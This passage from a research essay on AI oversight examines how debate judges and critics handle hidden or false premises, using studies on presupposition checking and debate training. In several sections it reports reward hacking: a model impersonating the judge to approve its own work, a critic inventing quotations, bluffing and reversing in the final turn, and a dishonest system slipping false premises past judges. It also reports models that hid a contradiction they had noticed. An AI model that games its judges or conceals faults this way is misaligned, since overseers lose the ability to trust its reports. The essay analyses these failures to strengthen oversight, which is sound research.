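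The list of assumptions can be formal even if the checks are not. The derivation for the lookup function works this way. S, P and R are letters, and the claims on lines 1 and 2 come from a judge who read some code. The rules only ensure that R can't appear without S until someone verifies S, and they don't require anyone to define "right". Similarly, in the Lean proof by Daura Serrano and colleagues, people have to assess the 17 results from the literature, while Lean tracks where the proof uses them.

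*Prove What You Can* (2026) applies a partial approach to arguments in ordinary language. Its system formalises each inference separately and tries to prove it from the premises cited for it. If the formalisation or the proof fails, the system leaves that inference out of the validated set but doesn't count it against the model. It then labels the whole argument fully validated, partially validated or not validated. This avoids rejecting an argument merely because it is hard to formalise. For verification, though, someone would have to list each omitted inference as an assumption, because otherwise the one step that fails could go unnoticed in a partially validated argument.

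The reply works only for assumptions that somebody has written down. The judge's first answer also presupposed that the requested number is in the list, and the derivation has no letter for that assumption. If a judge approves S → P without proof, the rules allow it. But if someone defines the search in Lean and tries to prove from that definition that it finds every requested number in a sorted list, the proof will fail until they add the missing premise to the statement.

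## The view that questions should assume nothing

When a question contains a hidden premise, as the judge's first question about the lookup function did, one remedy is to rewrite it before anyone answers. On this view, whoever writes the questions should turn each presupposition into a separate question, so that a judge never accepts a premise merely by answering.

### Turning presuppositions into questions

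The idea goes back to Kim and colleagues, who built a system for search questions. It looks for six kinds of wording that carry presuppositions, including question words, "the", possessives and verbs like "discover", and fills in a template for each. From "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" it produces "some linguist invented the lightbulb". It then uses a language model to look for support in a Wikipedia article and another template to write the reply. The templates are crude, and one turned "bachelor's degree" into the claim that a bachelor has a degree, but about 83% of the 162 presuppositions that one of the researchers checked were valid.

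Verifying the presuppositions was harder than generating them. The best verifier was right 79% of the time, compared with 78% for always giving the most common answer. But the verifier found some of the unsupported presuppositions, which always giving the most common answer would never do.

Roy Dipta and Ferraro leave the rewriting to a language model. Their system checks a claim against a document in three steps:

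1. A model breaks the claim into questions. "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928" becomes "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?"
2. The model rewrites each question to remove its presuppositions. This one becomes "Was there an Oscar in 1928?", "If there was, has any Bollywood movie won that?" and "If yes, which one was that?"
3. A reasoning model reads the claim, the document and the questions, and decides whether the document supports the claim.

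The first Oscars were in 1929, so the answer to the first question is no and the other two no longer matter.

The second question is still a conditional check, but it is legitimate because the first question settles its premise. The method therefore keeps conditions in questions and pairs each condition with another question that can settle it.

For the lookup function, "Given that the lists are sorted, does binary search find the item?" would become:

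- Is every list that a caller passes in ascending numerical order?
- Is every requested number in its list?
- If so, does binary search find the number's position?

The first of these is the question that nobody asked in the original example, and the second brings out the presupposition in "the item".

But rewriting a question can only recover what its wording assumes. Suppose the judge gets the questions "Does the function use binary search?" and "Is binary search a standard way to find an item?" Both answers are yes, and a careless reader may conclude that the function works. That conclusion depends on the callers' lists being sorted, which neither question assumes, so no rewriting of the questions will reveal the missing premise.

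A set of questions can also leave out part of the claim. Roy Dipta and Ferraro had a model compare their questions with an existing list of subclaims for each claim. The questions covered 87% to 89% of the subclaims, so someone who relied on them alone would have left the rest unchecked.

### Most of the gain comes from decomposition

Roy Dipta and Ferraro compared three conditions. In the first, the reasoning model saw only the claim and the document. In the second, it also saw the questions from step 1, and in the third, the rewritten questions from step 2. They used about 5,000 biomedical claims from the BioNLI dataset, 358 Wikipedia claims from the WiCE dataset, and three differently worded prompts for the reasoning model. The scores are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones.

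The table gives the results for QwQ-32B, an open model from 2025.

| Dataset and prompt | No questions | Ordinary questions | Rewritten questions | Change from decomposition | Further change from rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioNLI, prompt 1 | 72.3% | 76.7% | 77.7% | +4.4 | +1.0 |
| BioNLI, prompt 2 | 73.7% | 76.6% | 76.6% | +2.8 | 0.0 |
| BioNLI, prompt 3 | 77.6% | 78.0% | 78.3% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
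| WiCE, prompt 1 | 73.4% | 78.2% | 76.4% | +4.8 | −1.8 |
| WiCE, prompt 2 | 76.4% | 79.3% | 79.0% | +3.0 | −0.3 |
| WiCE, prompt 3 | 80.7% | 81.7% | 82.3% | +1.0 | +0.5 |

In the table, breaking the claim into questions added an average of 2.7 points over the six settings, and removing the presuppositions then barely changed the average. These results don't support Roy Dipta and Ferraro's statement that removing presuppositions consistently improves performance.

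The method worked better with a stronger model. With OpenAI's o4-mini on 300 of the biomedical claims, rewriting the questions added 1.3 to 3.5 points. Nearly all of the gain came from claims that the document didn't support. Accuracy on those rose by 4 to 8 points, while accuracy on supported claims fell by at most one. This is the pattern to expect if presuppositions had been hiding false premises. But 3.5 points is only about ten claims out of 300, and on the Wikipedia claims the same model's results ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 0.6. On a third dataset, whose claims average eight words, rewriting made no useful difference, probably because claims that short leave little to decompose.

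The cause of the gains is also uncertain. Roy Dipta and Ferraro didn't check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions. Rewriting makes the list of questions much longer, and the extra questions might help just by making the model read the document more closely. A fair comparison would add the same number of ordinary questions.

### A question on a list may go unanswered

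In one of their failures, the system departed far from the method. The claim was about a hormonal feature of a disease abbreviated as DM. The system expanded five ordinary questions to 20, adding ones like "Does DM exist?" but keeping all five originals with their presuppositions. It also put the questions out of order. The first was "If DM exists, does it have any features?", and the question that should have settled this condition came fourteenth. The reasoning model skipped many of the questions and wrongly concluded that the document didn't support the claim.

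Nothing in the system prevents this, because the prompts only instruct the reasoning model to consider the questions, and two of the three allow it to ignore any that seem irrelevant. A model can therefore answer the question about the Bollywood film without having answered the one about the Oscars. To satisfy the soundness rule, a program would have to withhold each conditional question until the earlier one had been answered, or mark the result as conditional.

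Roy Dipta and Ferraro tried having a model answer every question before the final verdict. This lowered accuracy in five of six settings, and they suggest that mistakes in the intermediate answers carried over into the verdict. So answering every question first can make the verdict less accurate when the answers are unreliable. For example, a model that wrongly answered no to "Was there an Oscar in 1929?" would reject a true claim about that year's winner.

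### Catching false premises and rejecting true ones

The most serious evidence against the method concerns this kind of mistake. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested many ways of handling false presuppositions on four sets of questions, giving each method questions with and without false presuppositions. In almost every setting, methods that caught more false presuppositions also rejected more true ones.

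An extreme example comes from a set of questions about cancer. One method has a model first decide whether a question contains a false assumption, then answer accordingly. With this method and no reference documents, Google's Gemini 3 Flash fully corrected 92 of 100 questions with false presuppositions, but it also told the user that something was wrong in 94 of 100 sound questions. The method would get an excellent score on a benchmark with only faulty questions.

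To find the cause, Wang and colleagues skipped the extraction step and gave models a list of correctly identified presuppositions to label true or false. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash without extra reasoning and the range for four smaller general-purpose models.

| Presuppositions and evidence | False ones correctly rejected | True ones correctly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer questions, Gemini, no documents | 93% | 33% |
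| Cancer questions, Gemini, web search | 96% | 31% |
| Cancer questions, smaller models | 61–100% | 7–42% |
| Questions from a database of facts, Gemini, no documents | 92% | 74% |
| Questions from a database of facts, Gemini, web search | 94% | 76% |
| Questions from a database of facts, smaller models | 67–99% | 9–45% |

Even the best checker wrongly rejected about a quarter of the true presuppositions. If each true presupposition independently has a 76% chance of acceptance, a question whose five presuppositions are all true passes only about 25% of the time.

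Wang and colleagues conclude that checkers reject whatever they can't prove. Their prompt makes this more likely because it allows only "true" and "false", so a model that has found no evidence either way has to choose one. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by having their system reply that it "could not verify" a presupposition, since one Wikipedia article rarely shows that something is false.

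Some of the cancer presuppositions are also not clearly true. In one question, a man writes that his wife's oncologist strongly recommended ending her pregnancy to improve her chances of surviving breast cancer. The annotator recorded the presupposition that ending a pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer treatment. This is too broad, so a model that rejects it isn't clearly mistaken. That may be one reason the acceptance rates are so much lower for the cancer questions.

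Other work has found the same trade-off. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that models told to check premises contested sound and false ones alike, with 57% false challenges. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, took about 13,000 claims, such as the false claim that the Great Sphinx is east of the Nile, and varied only the wording of the request, from neutral to increasingly taking the claim for granted. When the question was neutral, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its reasoning switched on, correctly rejected 84.0% of false claims and endorsed 80.3% of true ones. When the user called the claim widely accepted, it rejected 76.4% of false claims and endorsed 86.1% of true ones. Overall accuracy differed by one point. Neutral wording mostly made the model more inclined to disagree, which is useful only if wrongly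 accepting a claim does more harm than wrongly rejecting one.

### How often is a presupposition false?

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many questions contain a false presupposition. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions that people had put to a chatbot and found false presuppositions in about 13% of them. With so small a sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from 8% to 21%. Kim and colleagues estimated that an unverifiable presupposition explained about 21% of the unanswerable questions in a large collection of Google searches. About half of the collection was unanswerable, so this comes to roughly 11% of all questions, which is close to Wang and colleagues' figure.

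Wang and colleagues then calculated the score each method would get on a realistic mixture. Let P be the share of questions with a false presupposition, V_F a method's average score on those questions, and V_T its average score on the rest. Scores run from 1 to 5, and

weighted score = P × V_F + (1 − P) × V_T.

They report that answering directly, with no instruction about presuppositions, did best when P was 13%.

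Their detailed results for Gemini 3 Flash on the cancer questions, without reference documents, allow the same calculation for other values of P. Direct answering scored 2.19 on questions with a false presupposition and 5.00 on the others. *PreWoMe*, a method that extracts the presuppositions and uses them to write guidance for the answer, scored 4.52 and 3.64 respectively. A third method, which used software to tune the instructions on both kinds of question, scored 3.01 and 4.89. When P is 13%, the formula for direct answering gives 0.13 × 2.19 + 0.87 × 5.00 = 4.63.

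| Share with a false presupposition | Direct answering | Tuned instructions | *PreWoMe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.63 | **4.65** | 3.75 |
| 30% | 4.16 | **4.33** | 3.90 |
| 50% | 3.60 | 3.95 | **4.08** |
| 80% | 2.75 | 3.39 | **4.34** |

*PreWoMe* begins to outperform direct answering when about 37% of questions contain a false presupposition, and it begins to outperform the tuned instructions at about 45%. The tuned instructions do about as well as direct answering even at 13%. They score only slightly lower than direct answering on sound questions, perhaps because the tuning penalised both kinds of mistake. When the software tuned the instructions only on questions with false presuppositions, the scores were 4.90 and 2.56.

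The formula also gives equal weight to points lost on either kind of question. In oversight, a needless challenge usually leads only to an extra check, while missing a false premise can lead someone to approve a dangerous program. If 13% of questions had false presuppositions, *PreWoMe* would beat direct answering if a point lost on those questions mattered about four times as much as a point lost on the others.

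### When an interested party writes the questions

People who ask a chatbot for help normally want a correct answer, and their false presuppositions are honest mistakes. But an AI system defending its own work may benefit from a judge's mistake, so the 13% figure is weak evidence of how often such a system would use false presuppositions.

The cancer questions resemble this situation in that they were selected for fooling a model. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer-Myth*, started from 994 common myths and had a model write patients' questions that took them for granted. The same model then answered each question. If it missed the myth, the question went into the collection and could serve as an example for writing more; otherwise, the question became an example of what to avoid. Doctors removed unsuitable questions, leaving 585. The leading models of the time fully corrected at most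 27% of the false presuppositions. The questions written against Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that did best, were also the hardest for the other models, so a dishonest system may not need access to the judge it wants to fool.

Training by debate or reinforcement learning could produce the same selection without anyone intending it. If the system is rewarded when the judge approves, and a certain wording gets a false premise past the judge, training will make that wording more common. The share of false presuppositions then depends on the judge's policy. A judge who answers every question directly because false presuppositions are rare rewards the system for using more of them, so the share won't stay at 13%.

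An average over separate questions is also the wrong measure for a long argument. Suppose one of an argument's 100 questions falsely presupposes that all callers pass sorted lists. A judge who answers directly will score close to 5 on average but will still approve a function that returns wrong results.

Still, the most suspicious judge isn't necessarily the best one. In a debate, a dishonest opponent could attack a sound argument by listing its presuppositions until the judge rejects one. If the argument has five presuppositions, all true, and the judge accepts each at the 76% rate from before, this would succeed about three times in four. Such a judge can't tell honest arguments from dishonest ones, because it rejects both.

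The remedy is to treat a rejected presupposition as an open obligation, like the flagged answers described earlier, not as a refutation. Wang and colleagues deduct points when a model expresses doubt about a true presupposition. That is fair for a chatbot, because the user wanted an answer. In a verification record, a needless doubt about the lists adds one inspection of the callers and leaves a sound argument intact.

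Someone still has to do those inspections. If 13% of presuppositions were false and the checker performed like Gemini with web search on the database questions, only about 37% of its flags would point to a false one. If half were false, about 80% would. Better targeting may help. Wagner trained a simple classifier on models' internal states to recognise questions with false presuppositions, and used it to decide when a model should check premises. This tripled the proportion of challenges that were justified. However, the models had only 2 to 14 billion parameters, and on real questions from an online forum, the classifier ranked a sound and a faulty question correctly only about 70% of the time.

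### Where the questions can stop

The new questions have presuppositions too, which would be a problem even for a perfect checker. "Was there an Oscar in 1928?" assumes that "Oscar" refers to a particular prize. An example in Roy Dipta and Ferraro's prompt starts with "Is Christopher Nolan a director?", which assumes that there is such a person. "Does DM exist?" assumes that everyone agrees on what DM stands for. One of Wang and colleagues' prompts states that every question has at least one presupposition. If so, a procedure that turns every presupposition into a question will never finish.

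The number of questions to check would also grow quickly. One round of rewriting turned five questions about DM into 20. If every round had the same effect, three rounds would produce 320, and each new question would give the checker another chance to reject something true.

Kim and colleagues' program does one round of searching for presuppositions. It looks for only six kinds of wording and doesn't search the resulting statements for further presuppositions. The search is therefore sure to end, but where it stops depends on grammar, not on which presuppositions matter. A dishonest system could avoid detection by making its false premise a presupposition of one of those statements.

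A better test is whether the conclusion would still hold if the presupposition were false. "Does every caller pass a sorted list?" presupposes that the function has callers. If it has none, it never returns a wrong record, so the judge doesn't need to check that presupposition. The question also presupposes that "sorted" means the order the search relies on. If that is false, the answer could be yes and the search could still fail, so this presupposition needs its own question. The test requires judgement, but it removes most of the absurd questions.

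Questions about the presuppositions that matter can stop where we stop checking any other premise, at something the judge can inspect directly or at a declared base claim. Kim and colleagues in effect treat the linked Wikipedia article as their base, and their cautious wording reminds the reader that they checked no further.

The party whose work is under review shouldn't decide alone where the questions stop, because it could declare its false premise to be a base claim. In a debate, the opponent could have the right to reopen any base claim by giving up a few points, similar to the recursion payments in the 2020 rules. An opponent who knows about the unsorted list would accept that loss, while one who only wanted to delay the verdict would lose points with every challenge.

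## Whether models and judges contest false premises in practice

Giving an opponent the right to reopen a base claim helps only if the opponent notices that the claim is false and objects. The factual question the five views disagree about most is how often this happens. If critics and judges reliably object to false premises, the right to challenge is enough; otherwise, somebody has to record the premises or ask about them separately.

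Some researchers have given models faulty problems and counted how often the models objected. Others have had models debate a solution in front of a judge, which is closer to real oversight but reveals less about whether anyone contests a false premise.

### Problems with a planted fault

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,200 mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. Each problem came in three versions: the sound original, a version with a planted fault, and the faulty version plus an instruction to check the premises. A model got credit only if its answer pointed out the fault.

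The problems had four kinds of fault. Some contained two contradictory statements, such as that 10% of a library's books are in German and, later, that 20% are. Others included a false inference from several of the given facts. In the third kind, the model had to continue a partial solution that contained a wrong step. In the fourth, the model was given a faulty solution and then had to answer a related question that didn't concern the mistake.

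| Model | Objected without prompting | Objected when told to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| Average of all 15 models | 25.6% | 66.3% |

The figures for o4-mini suggest that models often don't report faults they can find. In one problem, Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but the amount she uses is also given as 182 yards. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 noticed the contradiction and went over it several times, then decided to ignore the quarter. Its final answer didn't mention the contradiction, so a reader wouldn't know that the model had chosen between two premises.

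Models objected most often to direct contradictions and least often to wrong steps in a partial solution. This is a problem for oversight, because a critic's main job is to examine steps that somebody else has written. Models also objected less often when the problems were harder. DeepSeek-V3 objected to about 48% of the faults in the easiest problems and 29% in the hardest.

These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are out of date. The main results also omit how often models objected to the sound originals, so some of the rise from 26% to 66% may reflect a general increase in objections, like the over-rejection of true presuppositions in other experiments.

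### Requests with something missing

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured false alarms. It gave 11 models 4,623 faulty requests to recommend films, books, news, products or local businesses, along with data about the user and the available items. For example, a user might ask for a book printed in type larger than 12 points when the data doesn't include type sizes. The model should point this out rather than recommend a book and invent its type size.

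On average, the models objected to 51.5% of the faulty requests without being told to look for faults. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and six other recent models scored between 54% and 60%, and two Llama 3.1 models scored 19% and 23%. The main evaluation did not test how the models did when told to look for faults.

| Fault in the request | Average rate of objection |
|---|---|
| It leaves out information needed to settle on a recommendation | 10.0% |
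| It contradicts itself or the data | 62.9% |
| It depends on information that isn't in the data | 76.8% |
| It asks for something the system can't or shouldn't do | 67.2% |

The figure for missing information is low partly because filling in a missing detail can be helpful. Someone who asks for a film without naming a decade may be happy for the assistant to choose. In an argument, however, silently filling the gap would smuggle in a premise. Chen and colleagues also cite Fan and colleagues, who found that reasoning models reason at length, to little effect, when a question has a missing premise.

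When the models objected, they were usually right. Given 400 faulty requests and sound versions of the same requests, they objected to 49.45% of the faulty ones and 0.55% of the sound ones. Wang and colleagues found false presuppositions in 13% of questions to a chatbot. If the same share of requests were faulty, about 93% of the objections would be justified. Unprompted objections therefore seem trustworthy but too rare.

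For the seven models whose reasoning was readable, Chen and colleagues divided each model's responses into ten groups by reasoning length. Detection peaked in the seventh group, where the reasoning identified the fault in 84% of cases but the final answer did so in only 63%. DeepSeek-R1's silence about the yarn was thus one of several such cases, and a critic's hidden reasoning can contain an objection that the judge never sees.

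### Debate training at Google DeepMind

How often models object unprompted to false premises when answering users may be a poor guide to how often they will object as critics in a debate. Critics are rewarded for objecting, while models answering users have little incentive to do so.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained models under this incentive. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward. Its usual failure is reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. The team used competition mathematics problems and withheld the known answers from the judge, using them only to measure accuracy.

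In the debates, Alice wrote a solution, Bob wrote a critique of at most 50 to 150 words, and the judge decided whether Alice's final answer was right. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both debating roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of votes for her, and Bob got the rest. In the baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution.

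Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% in the baseline and 74.7% with debate. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but as training continued, the baseline's accuracy declined while accuracy with debate stayed near its peak. That stability matters because developers without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

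Without an opponent, Alice learned to add remarks to her solutions in which she impersonated the judge or Bob and approved of her own work. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such remarks. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

### An accepted premise and a contested one

Kenton and colleagues mention that the baseline judge accepted unjustified claims and assumptions. They don't report how often, but it happens in one of their transcripts, which is about a problem where a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order. Whenever there is time, the secretary types the top letter. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed. The question is how many orders the secretary could type the remaining letters in after lunch.

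Alice assumed that letter 9 arrives right after the secretary types letter 8 and goes on top of the pile. Any selection of the first seven letters could still be in the pile, and each selection then gives one order, so she answered 2⁷, or 128. But the problem doesn't say when letter 9 arrives. If k of the first seven letters remain, the secretary could type letter 9 before, between or after them, which gives k + 1 possibilities, or could have typed it before lunch, which gives one more. Each selection therefore gives k + 2 orders, and the total over all selections is 704.

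The judge wrote that Alice "correctly states" when letter 9 arrives, and ruled in her favour. The rest of her argument follows from that premise, so a judge who only checked each step against the previous one would approve it too.

In another transcript, Bob contests a premise successfully. Alice has to minimise an expression that depends on the sum of three positive numbers whose product is 1. She correctly shows that under the problem's conditions this sum can't be less than about 3.62, but then assumes it can equal that bound. Bob points out that at this value the equation for the three numbers has only one real solution. The judge works through the algebra, agrees, and rules against Alice.

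The transcripts come from different problems, and the researchers chose them as illustrations. They show that a judge can accept a false premise and that a critic can expose one, but they don't show how often a critic changes the outcome.

### Critics who object to everything

Early in training, Bob often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end, he rarely did, even when he was instructed to confirm correct solutions. In some critiques, he correctly pointed out steps that Alice had skipped. In others, he complained about the wording of the problem, for instance that it didn't specify whether the numbers were real or complex. Such complaints occasionally won him some of the judge's votes but seldom a majority.

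Without the word limit, Bob produced long critiques and won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, who summarised the work under the same title, say Bob used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that a flaw was catastrophic and irrefutable. They worry that the limit also prevents some substantive critiques. An unstated premise can take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit may particularly hinder objections to such premises.

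Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't require Bob to be honest. Only Alice's first answer is used after training, and Bob's job is to attack that answer to make it as good as possible. This is a sensible training goal, but it means nobody contests Alice's premises once she is in use, unless the developer runs the debate again.

Kenton and colleagues also tested finding an error separately from convincing the judge. Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too reluctant to change its mind.

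A smaller project published in July 2026 had more trouble with false objections. It also trained debaters on competition mathematics. Qwen3-30B-A3B played both debaters, and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. Kenton and colleagues note that the proposer's accuracy rose even though the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. With the weak judge, debate did better than training the proposer alone on the judge's verdicts, but worse than training on the true answers. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longer debates, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and call it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The critic saw the whole solution, and the published analysis covers false objections, not accepted false premises.

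### Choosing the best of many arguments

Training is expensive, so in 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, imitated its effects with best-of-N sampling, which means generating many arguments and selecting those that did best with the judge. The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. The group used 28 questions covering programming, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique.

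In the baseline, which again had no critic, selecting solutions to the programming questions more strongly for the judge's approval made them less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. But selecting the most persuasive critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference to accuracy, which suggests most of the benefit came from having any critique at all. With so few questions, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

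Arcadia Alignment published two critiques of one program that show why accuracy isn't a measure of accepted premises. The program calculates the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a star-shaped network. For a star with a centre and two arms of length one, its formula gives 6. The weaker critique also got 6 and so found no error. The stronger one got 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong. The judge then gave the program essentially no chance of being correct, and Arcadia Alignment says the stronger critique successfully computed a counterexample.

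The right number is 5. The first step always reaches one of the two outer points. Each pair of steps after that leads back to the centre and out again, with a 50% chance of reaching the other outer point, so getting there takes four more steps on average. The program is wrong, but so is the number that the critique used to refute it. The verdict would count as a success in any measure of accuracy. The judge could answer only with a single word, so we can't tell whether it relied on the false number.

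### Weak judges who trust the critic

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debates without any training. A critic could agree or disagree with a proposed solution, and a weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was consultancy, in which the model that wrote the solution defends it without an opponent. A shorter version gave the judge only the solution. The scores are macro-F1, as in the tests of ARES.

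| Task | Debaters / judge | Debate | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
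| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Debate helped the stronger pairs most, mainly by leading judges to reject wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. In mathematics, debate outperformed consultancy partly because consultancy was a weak baseline. Hearing only the author's defence often led the weaker judges to accept wrong solutions. Two of the three mathematics judges did slightly better with the solution alone than with a debate.

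The judges depended heavily on the critic. For the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, meaning the share of relevant cases it identified, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues report this figure for two other pairs, and both showed the same pattern. Questions that the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which explains some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues think the judges often accepted the critic's view without checking it, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves. The weakest judges tended to summarise the arguments instead of checking them.

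A judge like this provides little protection against a premise the critic has missed. If the critic reports that every caller passes a sorted list, the judge will probably repeat that claim.

### What the debates left untested

The critics and judges in these debates saw whole solutions, and nobody divided the solutions into subclaims for separate debates. So none of the debates tested conditional checks where they are most dangerous, when a judge sees one step and takes the rest as given.

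| Experiment | What the critic saw | What the judge could answer | Evidence on accepted false premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Alice's full solution, without her hidden reasoning | Alice or Bob, depending on the final answer | Examples, but no rate |
| Arcadia Alignment | The full solution | Yes or no | Sample critiques, but no rate |
| Elasky and colleagues | The full solution | Correct or incorrect | No rate |

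The judges had no way to rule that a question's premise was false either. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, all the problems were solvable, and one of Alice's tricks for winning without solving a problem was to declare it flawed. A judge who can reject a question's premise therefore needs a way to check that the premise is false, or debaters will learn to escape hard questions by calling them flawed.

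The judges also ruled on final answers rather than reasoning. Under those rules, a solution that starts from a false premise but happens to reach the correct answer should win. Kenton and colleagues also point out that a judge who finds a flaw in the reasoning still has to work out whether the final answer is wrong, which can be much harder than recognising the flaw.

### What this means for the five views

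The results are encouraging for recursion and challenge because they suggest that rewards can motivate models to object. A model that objects to a quarter of faulty problems when trying to be helpful will object to nearly everything when rewarded for objecting. Making those objections informative is harder, and researchers managed it only with restrictions such as word limits and with judges who could do much of the work themselves. The judge at Google DeepMind could solve about two thirds of the problems without help. When the researchers weakened it by removing its reasoning and limiting its answers to 50 words, it became easier to fool, and Bob began to invent quotations and bluff. Giving Alice a rebuttal made up for part of the loss.

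Bob's success at classifying solutions indirectly supports the probability view. A model may contain information that an argument is probably wrong even if it can't persuade a judge, and an estimator can express that information as a probability. But Bob classified complete solutions and had true answers to learn from during training. Estimating the probability of each subclaim is a different task, and the small models in Guan and Hou's experiment failed at it.

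Premise records would help most with the faults that models detect but don't report. A requirement to list premises would have made DeepSeek-R1 write down that Mariah used 182 yards, which a checker could have compared with the quarter skein. Chen and colleagues also found that models criticised faulty requests better after people had removed irrelevant data, which is consistent with showing a checker only the premises a step uses. However, those people knew where the fault was, and a record-keeper who doesn't know might remove the evidence that exposes it.

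The results on Lean questions in Arcadia Alignment's experiment support using formal checking where it is possible. Adding a rebuttal made the selected proofs less accurate, and giving the prover more time to think worked better than debate. Outside the experiment, Lean can check whether a proof compiles, so only the theorem's statement would be left to debate.

Asking about premises separately looks useful because an explicit instruction raised how often models objected from 26% to 66% on average. Asking separately is also the only one of these remedies that could address the missing information in recommendation requests, which models pointed out 10% of the time. But even when instructed, the models missed a third of the faults, and asking more questions would cause more false alarms.

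Every view that relies on a second checker also depends on the two checkers making different mistakes. Suppose a critic and a judge each miss 34% of false premises, the average rate for models told to check. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same premise about 12% of the time. If they miss exactly the same premises, the figure stays at 34%, as it would with one checker.

Kenton and colleagues used a critic and judge from the same model family, as did Elasky and colleagues in every pairing they tested. Elasky and colleagues warn that this may make the two models' failures highly correlated. Arcadia Alignment's judges came from different families than its debaters, and a critic still helped, but the same model wrote both the solutions and the critiques. To test whether a shared family makes failures more correlated, researchers could plant false premises in arguments and record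 which ones the critic and the judge each miss. If pairs from one family miss the same premises more often than mixed pairs with similar individual error rates, developers should choose critics and judges from different families.
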